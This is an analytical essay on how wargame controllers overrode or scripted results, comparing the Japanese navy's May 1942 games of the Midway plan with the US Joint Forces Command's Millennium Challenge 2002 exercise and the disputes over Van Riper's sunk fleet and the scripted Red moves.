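# Rigged and scripted wargames: Japan's pre-Midway games and Millennium Challenge 2002

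## How wargames are judged, and the Japanese games before Midway

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides and rules or umpires decide the results. Armed forces use wargames to examine war plans, train staffs and try out new ways of fighting. Deciding the results is called adjudication, and it can be done by dice, tables, a computer model or expert judgement. A control group runs the game, sets its limits and can change its results. The sponsor is the person or organisation that orders or pays for the game and will use its results. In free play, each side chooses its own moves and either side can win. In a scripted game, those in charge fix moves or results in advance, whatever the players would have chosen.

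A wargame can test a plan or rehearse it. The purpose of a test is to find where the plan fails, so the opposing player needs the freedom to make it fail. A rehearsal teaches people their parts in a plan their commander has already settled, and a script may work very well for that. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a monograph from the US Army's staff college, accepts tight limits on the opponent in a rehearsal but finds them hard to justify in a test.

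Restoring lost forces can be legitimate. Suppose a lucky throw of the dice sinks half a fleet on the first morning of a game that should cover three weeks. If play stops there, nobody examines the landing or the supply lines. A reset, which restores lost forces or returns play to an earlier position, lets the game go on. The American controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 restored a sunk fleet for much the same reason. An override, in which the controllers replace a result produced by the game's own method, can correct a gross error in that method. Hanson allows such interventions if the controllers record the original result and their reasons for changing it, and thinks the lack of a record often does more harm than the intervention.

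### Four days aboard the Yamato

After five months of victories, the Japanese navy had to choose its next objective. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, wanted to seize Midway, an atoll north-west of Hawaii, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. The army and the Naval General Staff opposed this, but their opposition faded after Colonel James Doolittle's bombers took off from an American carrier and raided Japan on 18 April 1942. Under Yamamoto's plan, six carriers led by Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo would strike the atoll first, and Yamamoto's battleships would follow about 300 nautical miles behind. The planners assumed that the American fleet would be at Pearl Harbor when the attack began and would need three days to reach Midway.

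From 1 to 4 May the navy gamed this plan aboard Yamamoto's flagship, the battleship Yamato. Officially, the purpose was to find the plan's flaws while there was time to correct them. Officers came from the Naval General Staff, the Combined Fleet and the subordinate commands. Each staff worked separately and sent its messages by runner, to imitate the difficulty of controlling scattered forces at sea. Nagumo played himself, commanding the carriers. The name of the officer who played the Americans is lost. The game continued well past Midway to later operations against New Caledonia and Fiji, then Johnston Island and Hawaii.

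Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff, ran the game aboard Yamamoto's ship and was its chief umpire. Yamamoto was in effect the sponsor, and Ugaki had the last word on whether Yamamoto's plan worked. Officers who disputed a ruling had to take it up with Ugaki.

The schedule also left little time for a real test. Imperial General Headquarters issued the order to capture Midway on 5 May, the day after the games ended, according to the Demobilization Bureau's *Midway Operations*, a postwar history that former Japanese officers compiled. Few of the participants had had time to study the plan beforehand. Hanson infers that Yamamoto wanted the games to be a formality, but also considers the possibility that the plan stayed the same because it passed. Passing was weak evidence that the plan would work, because the umpires had removed its failures.

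### The nine hits

The most famous ruling of the four days came after the American player sent land-based bombers from Midway against Nagumo's carriers while the carriers' planes were away bombing the atoll. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, threw dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which spared the Akagi but left the Kaga sunk. When play moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji, the Kaga was back in the Japanese fleet.

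The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, an essay by its curator, Rob Doane, gives that sequence. Hanson names the Akagi as the ship that came back, probably by mistake, since in Hanson's own account Ugaki had already saved it.

Ugaki had a reasonable case for cutting the nine hits given by the dice to three. In the real battle on 4 June, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs on the same carriers from high altitude, and none hit. High-level bombers of the period could not reliably hit a warship turning at speed, and an umpire who knew this might well have thought nine hits absurd. Even Ugaki's three were too many. Peter Perla, whose book *The Art of Wargaming* is a standard work, made the same defence in a passage that Galarneau reproduced in *Japanese Midway Wargame* (1991), a post to an internet discussion group. Hanson also grants that the correction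 may have been sound.

The B-17s' misses support the low score more than they support Ugaki's judgment as umpire. They came a month after the game, and his reasons at the time may have been different. According to the Naval War College Museum, Ugaki believed that the Americans would not attack so aggressively and that the carriers could defend themselves. Neither belief concerns the accuracy of level bombing. Midway could also send up dive-bombers and torpedo planes, so a low score for one kind of aircraft did not show whether the carriers were safe while their own planes were away.

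The Kaga's return is harder to defend than the cut from nine hits to three, because these operations formed a sequence. Between unrelated games, a reset would be routine. Under the plan in the Demobilization Bureau's history, most of the Midway force was to gather at Truk, in the central Pacific, around 20 June and begin the next campaign in early July. A carrier lost off Midway could not have been there. By putting it back, the umpires let the navy practise the Fiji operation at full strength without considering what it might lose at Midway.

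Defending one ruling does not answer the wider complaint. Mitsuo Fuchida, the airman who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor and who attended all four days, wrote that every operation from Midway to Hawaii was carried out in the games without the slightest difficulty. He put this down largely to Ugaki, who "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires". A single correction towards realism is good umpiring, but that defence does not cover a long run of corrections that all help the same side, even if each has an argument behind it.

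The navy had shown that it could learn from a bad result. In September 1941, as Hanson recounts, it gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor with an American side under Captain Kanji Ogawa, who had observed the harbour's defence exercises. Ogawa's patrols found the attackers, his defenders disrupted both waves of aircraft, and the Japanese side lost two carriers. The staff then changed the plan so that the carriers would approach from the north in a fast run by night, and the navy later attacked in much that way. In February 1942, games of an offensive towards India, which Ugaki himself had favoured, went badly, and the idea was soon dropped.

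### How far to trust Fuchida

No records of the May games survived the war, if any were kept. The story of the dice comes from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which Fuchida and Okumiya published in Japan in 1951. The book appeared in English in 1955, and Western historians relied heavily on it for decades.

Fuchida was badly wrong on other matters. He wrote that when the American dive-bombers arrived on 4 June, the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a strike of their own, with the planes ready on deck. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully refuted this in *Shattered Sword* (2005). The carriers' surviving air group records list fighters taking off and landing until about ten minutes before the bombs fell, and a deck in use for that could not also hold a waiting strike force. *The Victory—Barely* (Cox, 2017), an account by the director of the US Navy's history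 command, also puts the strike planes below in the hangars. According to an essay on the site Wargame Space, when Parshall and Tully consulted Japanese experts on the point, one replied that Fuchida's book contained "transparent lies" and belonged to a class of postwar memoirs meant to hide their writers' own failures. Fuchida also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS Missouri.

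Fuchida has had defenders. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida*, renewed the attack on him. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, then called Parshall's work unsound and Parshall biased, and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in the dispute was whether Fuchida had demanded a third strike at Pearl Harbor, a question that does not bear on the games aboard the Yamato.

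*Shattered Sword* and Ugaki's diary, published in English as *Fading Victory*, are the obvious checks on the dice story, but they give it limited support. In *Shattered Sword*, Parshall and Tully, who did more than anyone to discredit Fuchida, accept his account here and dismiss the games as "four days of scripted silliness". Hanson's notes show that their source for the bomber ruling is Fuchida and Okumiya's book, so they add their judgement but no independent evidence. Hanson cites the diary for the February games, for the point that the plan came through the May games almost unchanged, and for a later session on 25 May. For the nine hits he cites only Fuchida and Okumiya's book and *Shattered Sword*. The Naval War College Museum's curator knows of no other account that supports the ruling.

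The curator, however, undercounts the witnesses. He mentions only one participant who survived to tell the story, but according to Hanson, Okumiya was the umpire who threw the dice. Hanson calls him "a key voice, though hardly an impartial one", which seems right. Two men who were in the room told the story, but they told it in the same book, which blames the high command for the defeat. Ugaki probably did reduce the number of hits, much as they describe, but the exact figures and the impression of constant meddling rest on their word.

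### The carriers on the flank

Whether the games raised the danger that actually destroyed the fleet matters more than the dice, and the evidence on that question is broader. Fuchida and Okumiya wrote that Nagumo's force operated so recklessly in the game that it drew criticism. Someone asked what the force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its planes were attacking Midway, and Ugaki warned that this possibility needed more thought. This detail deserves some credence because it reflects well on Ugaki, whom their book otherwise blames.

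In Hanson's account, which draws on later historians, Yamamoto asked the question at the end of the games. Commander Minoru Genda, Nagumo's air officer, replied only with a motto, "Gaishu isshoku!", loosely "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto criticised Nagumo for having no plan for such a case and told him to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case the American carriers came early.

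Hanson also describes a second override, drawing on *Shattered Sword* and on Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer who wrote a harsh critique of the navy. In this account, the American player's carriers arrived much earlier than the plan allowed, struck from the exposed flank and badly damaged Nagumo's ships. An umpire declared the move "impossible", shifted the American carriers and replayed the turn, despite the player's tearful pleas.

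Retellings often combine the two rulings. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the US Navy's official overview, the American player did what Admiral Chester Nimitz would do in June, the umpire ruled it impossible, and the Japanese losses were reversed. In the post that Galarneau was answering in 1991, American carriers sank two Japanese carriers, which the referees then refloated. In the fuller accounts, land-based bombers had sunk the carrier that was revived, and it was a separate attack from the flank that was ruled impossible.

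If Chihaya's story is accurate, the second ruling was much worse than the first, and nobody can defend it by pointing to a weapon's poor record. The plan depended on the American fleet being in harbour, and the umpire forbade the other side to act against that assumption. The game therefore could not test what would happen if the assumption failed, which is the purpose of such a test.

### What changed before the fleet sailed

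Yamamoto's spoken order about the reserve seems to have been the only result of the flank discussion, and the written plan barely changed. He also rejected two proposals to station the Yamato where it could relay enemy transmissions, which Rear Admiral Kusaka, Nagumo's chief of staff, feared the carriers' radios would miss. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Dallas Isom links it to one of the great blunders of the battle, while Parshall and Tully hold that the carriers could receive the signals perfectly well.

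Nagumo had never liked the Midway plan, but he kept his doubts to himself. Yamamoto had rebuked him for lack of aggression after Pearl Harbor, and Nagumo said privately that he would rather die at Midway than be called a coward. A commander in that position is unlikely to raise his objections during a game, even if the umpires are fair.

After the games, in the Battle of the Coral Sea on 7 and 8 May, American aircraft sank the light carrier Shoho and hit the Shokaku with three bombs, and the Zuikaku lost so many planes that it could not fight. Yamamoto kept the plan, although Nagumo would have four carriers at Midway instead of the six he had in the games.

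On 25 May the staffs met again aboard the Yamato for final planning and gaming. Admiral Takeo Takagi, who had commanded at the Coral Sea, gave a detailed report, but Hanson finds no sign that it led anyone to reconsider the plan. He suspects that the session was closer to a rehearsal than a true wargame. According to *Countdown to Midway*, an account by the naval blogger Steeljaw Scribe that draws on *Shattered Sword*, officers at the session noticed a gap in the air search south of the line from Hawaii to Midway, through which an American force could pass unseen. Others worried that Yamamoto's battleships would be too far behind to help the carriers. Nagumo and his staff assured Yamamoto that they could handle any such contingency. Nagumo's carriers also needed an extra day before they could sail, but Yamamoto would not postpone the landing because of the tides at Midway, which left the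 carriers one less day to subdue the island.

Nagumo's action report, which the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence published in translation as *The Japanese Story of the Battle of Midway* (1947), records his thinking on the eve of the battle. He did not believe that a powerful carrier force was near, and if one came, he expected to destroy it after dealing with Midway. He also expected his fighters and guns to handle aircraft from the island. The May games had raised both dangers.

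### The real losses

On the morning of 4 June, Nagumo at first did what Yamamoto had asked. While half of his aircraft attacked Midway, he kept torpedo planes ready for use against ships. Then the leader of the strike radioed that the island needed a second attack, and Nagumo ordered the torpedoes replaced with bombs. About 45 minutes later a search plane reported ten American ships, and about half an hour after that it reported a carrier among them. By then the planes were partway through rearming and could not take off immediately. Nagumo decided to recover the Midway strike first and then attack with all his aircraft together.

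American attacks on the carriers had so far failed. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Sacrifice*, B-26 bombers from Midway launched torpedoes at the Akagi, which avoided them. Cox describes a series of uncoordinated attacks that scored no hits. At about 10.20, dive-bombers from the carriers Enterprise and Yorktown happened to arrive overhead almost together. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted four hits on the Kaga, two on the Akagi and three on the Soryu, though Cox gives the Akagi only one direct hit. The survey's total of nine matches Okumiya's dice by coincidence. All three ships were lost, as was the Hiryu after a later attack.

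In the real battle, Japan therefore lost both of the carriers that the dice had sunk and two more, but the cause was different. High-level bombers from Midway, whose hits Ugaki had reduced in the game, missed every time. Carrier aircraft did the damage, attacking from the flank at what Hanson judges to be essentially the time and place of the attack that the other umpire had disallowed. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway Interrogation of Japanese Officials*, an officer of the Kaga told his American questioners after the war that the force had feared dive-bombing more than any other form of attack. He had not known that an American carrier was in the area.

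## Millennium Challenge 2002: the surprise attack and the refloated fleet

Sixty years after Midway, an American control group also restored a sunk fleet, and this case is much better documented. The general in charge answered reporters' questions a month later, and his command wrote a 752-page report. The commander of the opposing side wrote a separate, secret report, and the Pentagon released much of it eleven years after a researcher first asked (National Security Archive, 2024).

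### The exercise

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress ordered the exercise and wanted it to include live troops as well as simulation. US Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for getting the armed services to fight together, organised it. The exercise took two years to prepare and cost about $250 million. About 13,500 people took part at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites. The command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted.

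General William "Buck" Kernan led the command, and Major General Dean Cash directed its experiments. In a press briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, Kernan and Cash (2002) described a programme to examine 11 major concepts and 73 smaller initiatives. Kernan called it "an experiment in experimenting". To simulate the war, the staff linked 42 computer models that the services had built separately. At times as many as 60 ran together.

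The main subject of the exercise was rapid decisive operations, a proposed way of fighting. Cash traced the concept to a request from General Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to finish in weeks what then took months. It relied on an "operational net assessment", which pooled intelligence from the services and agencies and treated the enemy as a system whose reactions planners could predict. Cash loosely described the assessment as a tool for letting the staff see and know everything.

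The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Blue represented US forces. Red represented the adversary, a rogue general whom his weak government no longer controlled, and who held disputed islands and had chemical and biological weapons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), which drew on leaks, placed the conflict in Iran but described the regime as behaving more like Iraq's.

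*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), based on interviews with most of the senior officials, puts Blue at 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and Red at 90. Retired General Gary Luck led the control group. Bell and his corps were late replacements for a headquarters that had prepared for 18 months before it left for Afghanistan in June, so they had to learn the new tools in a hurry. Kernan presented the quick handover as a success for those tools, but it also meant that Blue's staff had little practice with them when Red attacked.

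Red's commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who doubted that better sensors and networks would make war predictable. Kernan chose him because he was, in Kernan's words, a "devious sort of guy". Van Riper had complained about the handling of a 2001 experiment, and the command had promised him free play the next time. Shortly before the start, Kernan said in public that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

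### Why Red struck first

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, dated 12 August, describes the exercise from Red's side. The scenario was set five years in the future but followed the real calendar dates. A diplomatic note of 20 July threatened his forces with "all necessary means". On 25 July Blue and its regional partners gave him eight demands to meet by 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July, and he expected Blue to attack at the deadline. According to Zenko, the last demand was that he surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, and Blue rebuffed him. He knew that Washington had recently announced a policy of striking threats before they matured. Early on 27 July a second group of amphibious ships, which carry marines and their landing craft, came through the strait, and he "saw no option" except to strike first.

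Much of this pressure came from the exercise's design. Zenko explains that the ultimatum was meant to meet the exercise's requirement for "forcible entry", a landing against opposition, which the live troops were waiting to carry out. Van Riper accepted that the exercise could not let negotiations succeed, but he complained that Blue never started any, even to hide its intentions.

The design also put the fleet within Van Riper's reach. In the 17 days between the last planning session and the start of play, Blue's carrier group, amphibious ships and mine-clearing force sailed into the Gulf. Van Riper had planned to oppose them with mines and missiles fired from merchant ships, but the control group forbade it because Blue could not adjust its plans during the interval. The fleet therefore entered the Gulf safely but was then exposed in narrow waters. If Red had been free to contest the passage,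 Blue might have lost ships sooner or kept the carrier outside the Gulf.

### Why Blue did not see it coming

Blue expected to read Red's communications, so Van Riper kept the important ones off the radio. Couriers carried his most sensitive messages, and control towers used flashing lights to launch aircraft. According to the leaks behind the U.S. Naval Institute account, Red also used motorcycle messengers and kept a fleet of small boats moving about until their pattern looked normal. A code word in the broadcast call to prayer then set off the attack. Because distances in the strait are short, the boats could stay close to the warships without making their purpose obvious.

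Blue still had warnings. On 26 July Red rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue did not react. An intelligence summary that Van Riper quotes had noted flights by groups of Red aircraft over water. It described them as consistent with training to hit a major American ship with air- and surface-launched missiles at almost the same moment, which was very close to Red's actual plan.

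In September, Cash acknowledged that the net assessment had "obviously" failed, and that the experimenters, who could see both sides, knew it was failing before Red struck. Bell had sensed an attack coming, partly through constant discussion with other commanders over the new network, but his staff had not. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blogger's review of the official explanations, treats this gap as a fault in the simulation. Cash mentioned modelling faults, but he attributed the staff's failure to the concept and the way the military planned. He also said the command had required the staff to use the new tools without changing its old planning methods. The surprise was therefore a finding about what the experiment was testing, even if every missile hit was an error.

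### Counting the ships

The order of events in Van Riper's report suggests that the attack came on 27 July. According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects a carrier group. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

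Van Riper's report lists small boats, the fishing fleet and mini-submarines among the assets that had "minimal effects" in the exercise, and its table of naval losses records missile hits. Many retellings nevertheless give speedboats the main role.

A retired naval officer assessed the damage those hits would have done to each ship. He had 30 years' experience in surface ships and had commanded the group that teaches Pacific crews damage control and firefighting. He judged that the losses were heavy and included major warships and amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It returned many of the others in the table as fully operational. Van Riper calls the control group's figure "re-engineered" and says it was based on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

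Other accounts give two larger totals. A Guardian account, quoted by a reader in the comments on Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), gives 16 ships, including the carrier and two Marine helicopter carriers. Zenko gives 19, as does *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a Washington Post article by Jones, the researcher who got the report released. The totals most likely differ because people counted different things. The officer's table separates ships destroyed from ships out of action, and it mixes warships with supply ships and other support vessels. A count of sunk warships alone would be lower than a count of every vessel Red knocked out. The difference does not affect the dispute, because the carrier is lost in both versions and both totals are far above the control group's four.

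The control group's figure of four matters more because it confuses overriding a result with resetting the game. Jones reports that an adjudicator said the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real war. That is a reason to override the result and correct the estimate of losses. The need to keep playing justifies only a reset, which can leave the losses on record. According to Van Riper, the control group took the number it needed for a reset and recorded it as the result of the battle. Anyone who later assessed the concept from the official tally would have concluded that the fleet's fighting ships had survived a mass missile attack.

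### Was the sinking real?

The strongest evidence against the attack is that the simulated fleet was in view of the shore, when it would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Kernan explained that the live amphibious ships had to exercise in fixed lanes near the coast to keep clear of commercial shipping. The simulation then moved its ships to match the live ones, and Red attacked at about that time. The Navy complained bitterly to Kernan that it never fought that close to shore. A reporter asked whether the exercise was also a test of fighting in crowded coastal waters, which the Navy said it wanted to do. Cash did not think so, but he conceded that the staff might have anticipated the danger.

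Kernan also described a fault in the ships' simulated defences. The Navy's model assumed open sea. When the staff switched it on in a Gulf full of airliners and merchant ships, the defences began attacking civilian traffic, so the staff shut that part of the model off. This may have let through missiles that real ships would have stopped. When a reporter asked whether it explained the cruise-missile losses, Kernan called it "a possibility" and said he had not yet been able to assess what had happened.

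Van Riper's report deals with a different fault. After the attack, the staff found that one type of Blue missile could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the linked models. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, as if Blue would have stopped them all. This saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam. The other ships had presumably taken enough hits from surface-launched missiles to be lost anyway. The recount corrects generously for that fault, but not for the one Kernan described. Working defences might also have stopped many of the surface-launched missiles, and the recount left the fleet where it was rather than back over the horizon.

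Some of the models' errors helped Blue. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more of one kind of anti-missile weapon during the exercise than it could have had in 2007. He advised against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success against ballistic missiles.

Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical essay by a naval blogger, argues that the two faults Kernan described gave Van Riper a clean shot and left him no basis for claiming victory. It also makes the fair point that an exercise confines ships to a small area that the opposing commander can guess, while a real carrier can hide. Kernan hinted at the same advantage when he said that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue had to do certain things. But the essay acknowledges that the official report does not attribute the losses to the computer faults.

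A harsher charge is that Van Riper cheated. According to Naval Gazing, the naval analyst Stuart Slade claimed that Red made its attackers appear from nowhere and put missiles on boats too small to carry them. Two comments on the Fabius Maximus page make much the same claim. The site's editor asked for documentation both times, but none appears there. Van Riper's report says that before the exercise Red had to submit detailed evidence for every capability it wanted, and that the standard for acceptance seemed high. He has an interest in defending himself, but his denial is better supported than the accusation.

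Together, the faults make the scale of the disaster unreliable. A fleet farther out with its defences working would probably have lost fewer ships, though nobody can say how many fewer. The best way to find out was to run the same attack again with the ships in their proper places, which is fairly easy in a computer simulation. Van Riper's report doesn't mention a rerun.

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is a partial check on the exercise, since it was fought in the same waters. American ships reportedly defended themselves successfully, which is evidence against the idea that such a fleet is helpless in the Gulf. It is weaker evidence about the 2002 attack, which depended on firing first, from close range, at crews who did not expect it, because ships already at war are on guard. Iran nevertheless closed the Strait of Hormuz, which fits a different part of Van Riper's plan.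 He called that part "anti-access", and it included the mines and attacks from merchant ships that the control group had ruled out before play began. A weaker country can make the strait too dangerous for shipping without sinking a carrier. The war therefore supports his general warning about access to the Gulf much better than it supports a loss of 16 or 19 ships in ten minutes.

### The case for refloating

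When Luck telephoned to say that Van Riper had "slimed all of the ships", Kernan had real troops waiting to carry out the forcible entry. Zenko places them at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin. The war in Afghanistan limited what the services could spare, and the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Without a Blue fleet, the scenario had no place for the landing, a central part of an exercise in which Congress had demanded live forces. Kernan told the control group to refloat the ships. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he said later.

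General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the argument more simply. If Red killed him on the first day, he could sit idle for the next 13 days, or the controllers could bring him back and get 13 more days of experiment out of him. His numbers were loose, since the attack came on the fourth day of an exercise lasting more than three weeks, but the reasoning is sound. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the game would have stopped at once without the reset. Early Red victories followed by a reset are not uncommon in military exercises, according to Naval Gazing. Even *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*, which sides with Van Riper on larger matters, finds no problem with refloating the fleet.

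Nextgov (2002) reported that Pace also distinguished an experiment, which those in charge can tinker with to see what results, from an exercise, which is closer to free play. This distinction supports the reset but not moving on quickly from the attack, because an experiment exists to produce results like this one. Cash said that in his job he wanted a concept to fail, worked hard to make it fail, and then documented why. By that standard, Red's attack was the most valuable result the command got that summer, and it came within the first four days.

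Bell spoke of "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson", and Zenko writes that Blue applied the lessons and fought off Red's later attacks with the restored fleet. It is hard to judge how much the lessons helped, because from 29 July the control group was also deciding what Red could do.

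## Millennium Challenge 2002: the scripted fighting and the claims of success

On 18 July 2002, six days before Millennium Challenge began, General Kernan told reporters that it was "free play" and that Red could win. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone 2002), published by the armed forces' press service, reports that he also stressed at that briefing that it was an experiment. He expected some of the things under test to fail, though most would probably work. Congress and the Defense Department planned to use the data to judge how well the forces were adapting to new threats. The command later explained that play had not been free because this was an experiment. Kernan had indeed called it one before it began, but he had promised free play as well.

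Van Riper had reason to want the promise. In Unified Vision 2001, an earlier experiment by the same command, he played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. According to Zenko, the controllers told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations, one of its new concepts. Van Riper complained that this was untrue. According to a former member of the command's staff, commenting on the Fabius Maximus page, the command's literature on the exercise also attributed supportive remarks to him that he had not made.

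A game set in the future requires assumptions about future sensors. But the controllers assumed that Blue would find the missiles, so the missiles' destruction in the game was not evidence that Blue could find them.

### What the control group changed

Some of the limits on Red in 2002 came from the equipment. Red wanted terrorists to shoot down an airliner carrying American forces on 27 July. The control group refused because the computer running Blue's deployment schedule had too little spare memory to stop or change the run. This example and most of the dated evidence below come from Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which quotes the control group's messages and usually gives the group's reasons.

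The night rules also began as a practical measure. The control group did not have enough people to run Blue's side of the simulation around the clock, so it declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental" and barred Red from starting any significant attack during them. On 28 July, the day after Red's surprise attack, it told land forces not to start major combat at night and ordered Red's ships to stay where they were. Early on 29 July it changed the rules again so that both sides could move, but only Blue's land forces could start a fight. Zenko describes a rule that bound both sides equally, which is closer to the 28 July version than to its replacement. Van Riper objected more to losing half of every day than to the repeated changes, which he thought did little harm in themselves.

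The decisive change also came on 29 July. Van Riper gave his orders that morning, then found his chief of staff, George Utter, giving the Red staff different ones. Utter, a retired Army colonel who worked full-time for the command, had received the new instructions from the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, who was also his boss outside the exercise. The control group explained that Blue had "not set conditions for conducting forcible entry operations", the live landings, so it had to rearrange Red's forces in the models to match the live events. According to Van Riper, the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor, who advised that side, set the main conditions of the battle from then on.

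Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told the Red staff to follow Utter's orders and gave up command, partly to spare Utter from having to choose between two superiors. He stepped down after six days but stayed for the remaining 17 as an adviser, so he was still present for the August events he described in his report. *ex general says wargames were rigged* (2002), a news story reposted on a blog, inaccurately says he quit the role midway.

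Blue's landings needed a safe route through Red's air defences. On the afternoon of 29 July, a control group message listed, for each type of Red anti-aircraft missile, which batteries had their radars on, so Blue could detect them. In the first phase of the plan, these batteries would "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes did not clear the way, the controllers would switch off any batteries that survived. A second message that evening said that a battery at Ajo was still active near the paratroopers' route and would probably have to be turned off. Zenko adds that the control group forbade Red to fire on the V-22 and C-130 aircraft carrying the landing force.

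The paratroopers had to jump on schedule because the drop was live, but the simulation did not have to keep the sky clear of missiles. The real aircraft were flying over American training ranges, so the controllers could have let Red's simulated missiles fire, recorded the losses and then restored the force for the next phase.

Officials gave several reasons for refusing to let Red use chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper said he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue's troops invaded the mainland. The exercise director answered that this did not fit the persona written for Red's commander. Van Riper maintained that the persona he had received was clearly ready to use chemical weapons against an invasion. When Utter asked again on 1 August, the control group said the exercise was classified only as secret and Blue's response would require a higher classification. On 3 August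 it told Red that Blue's senior mentor was taking control of the location of Red's chemical weapons.

In September, Kernan gave a more practical explanation in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. A real commander, he said, would wait for a contaminated landing area to clear or land somewhere else, but Kernan had the transport aircraft only briefly and had few other places to train. Those limits were a good reason to protect the landing, but they did not justify letting one side's adviser decide where the other side kept its most dangerous weapons.

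On 5 August, while planning to assault four disputed islands in the Strait of Hormuz, Blue found that it could not gather enough strength against the defenders. The control group told Red to script a surrender on two of the islands so that Blue could concentrate its planning on the other two. Van Riper saw three possible causes for Blue's difficulty. The designers might have made Red too strong, Blue's intelligence method might have directed its attacks poorly, or the models might have left Red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second cause would count against the concepts, and the scripted surrender removed an opportunity to find out which one was responsible.

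Red's commander, the character Van Riper had played, died on 9 August. Red had begun entering the commander's location in the models on 1 August, once it was clear that Blue was hunting him, but Blue's sensors did not find him. From 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day, leading up to a special operations raid that would be the scenario's climax.

Zenko writes that by the end Blue had destroyed Red's air and naval forces, secured the shipping lanes and dealt with Red's chemical and biological weapons. Van Riper pointed out that Red still held its southern mainland, and that Blue had needed 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive. He did not consider the campaign rapid or decisive, even with the controllers' help.

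### The raid and the database

Another special operations raid shows how scripting could create evidence for a concept. The operational net assessment was supposed to help Blue's staff find the people and places whose loss would hurt Red most. In a fair test, the staff would search its database, identify a target and plan an attack, and the controllers would decide whether it worked.

Early in the exercise, Blue planned a raid on a terrorist organisation called Black Star and on the Gulf Fishing Company, a separate group with its own aims. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander discussed the plan at length and presented it as a sign that the net assessment could allow a small, well-aimed attack to replace a large one. According to Van Riper, however, a special operations cell inside the control group had given the information directly to Blue's staff, and it had not come from the database.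 He said the controllers later "reversed-engineered" the operation to connect it to the database.

The scenario writers had supplied the target, but an analyst who looked only at the final records would have found the intelligence in the database and a raid that matched it, and would naturally have concluded that the method had found the target. The controllers built the raid on Red's commander in much the same way, by writing intelligence that put him and the head of Black Star in the same place.

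At the September briefing, Cash told reporters about a commander who had struggled to choose between a large conventional attack and a strike on two individuals. The net assessment persuaded him to choose the smaller strike, a point he stressed at a review. Cash was probably describing one of these raids, and he offered it as evidence of the concept's value. The story may still show that a commander found the method's reasoning persuasive, but it cannot show that the method supplied sound intelligence.

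### Three official verdicts

In August the Army Times, a private newspaper that covers the Army, published Van Riper's complaints. It also reported that the command's spokesman, Navy Captain John Carman, said the exercise had validated all the major concepts. Senior officials said the same at press conferences, according to Zenko. An article from AFCEA, a trade association for military communications, also reported that the exercise "tested and validated" experimental concepts.

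Kernan was more cautious on 17 September. Of the four main concepts, he was taking only two forward for approval.

| Concept | What it was | Kernan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standing joint force headquarters | A permanent team of about 55 specialists, ready to form the core of a commander's staff in a crisis | Take forward |
| Joint interagency coordination group | Civilian officials who connect a regional military command with other government departments | Take forward, with some further work |
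| Effects-based operations | Planning that combines military, diplomatic, economic and information measures to change an enemy's behaviour | Sound, but not ready |
| Operational net assessment | A shared body of intelligence that treats the enemy as a system and predicts its reactions | A great idea, but the tools did not exist yet |

Kernan also wanted immediate investment in two communications tools. One was the collaborative information environment, a common network on which commanders and staffs could talk and share information. The other let a commander plan with the staff while in flight.

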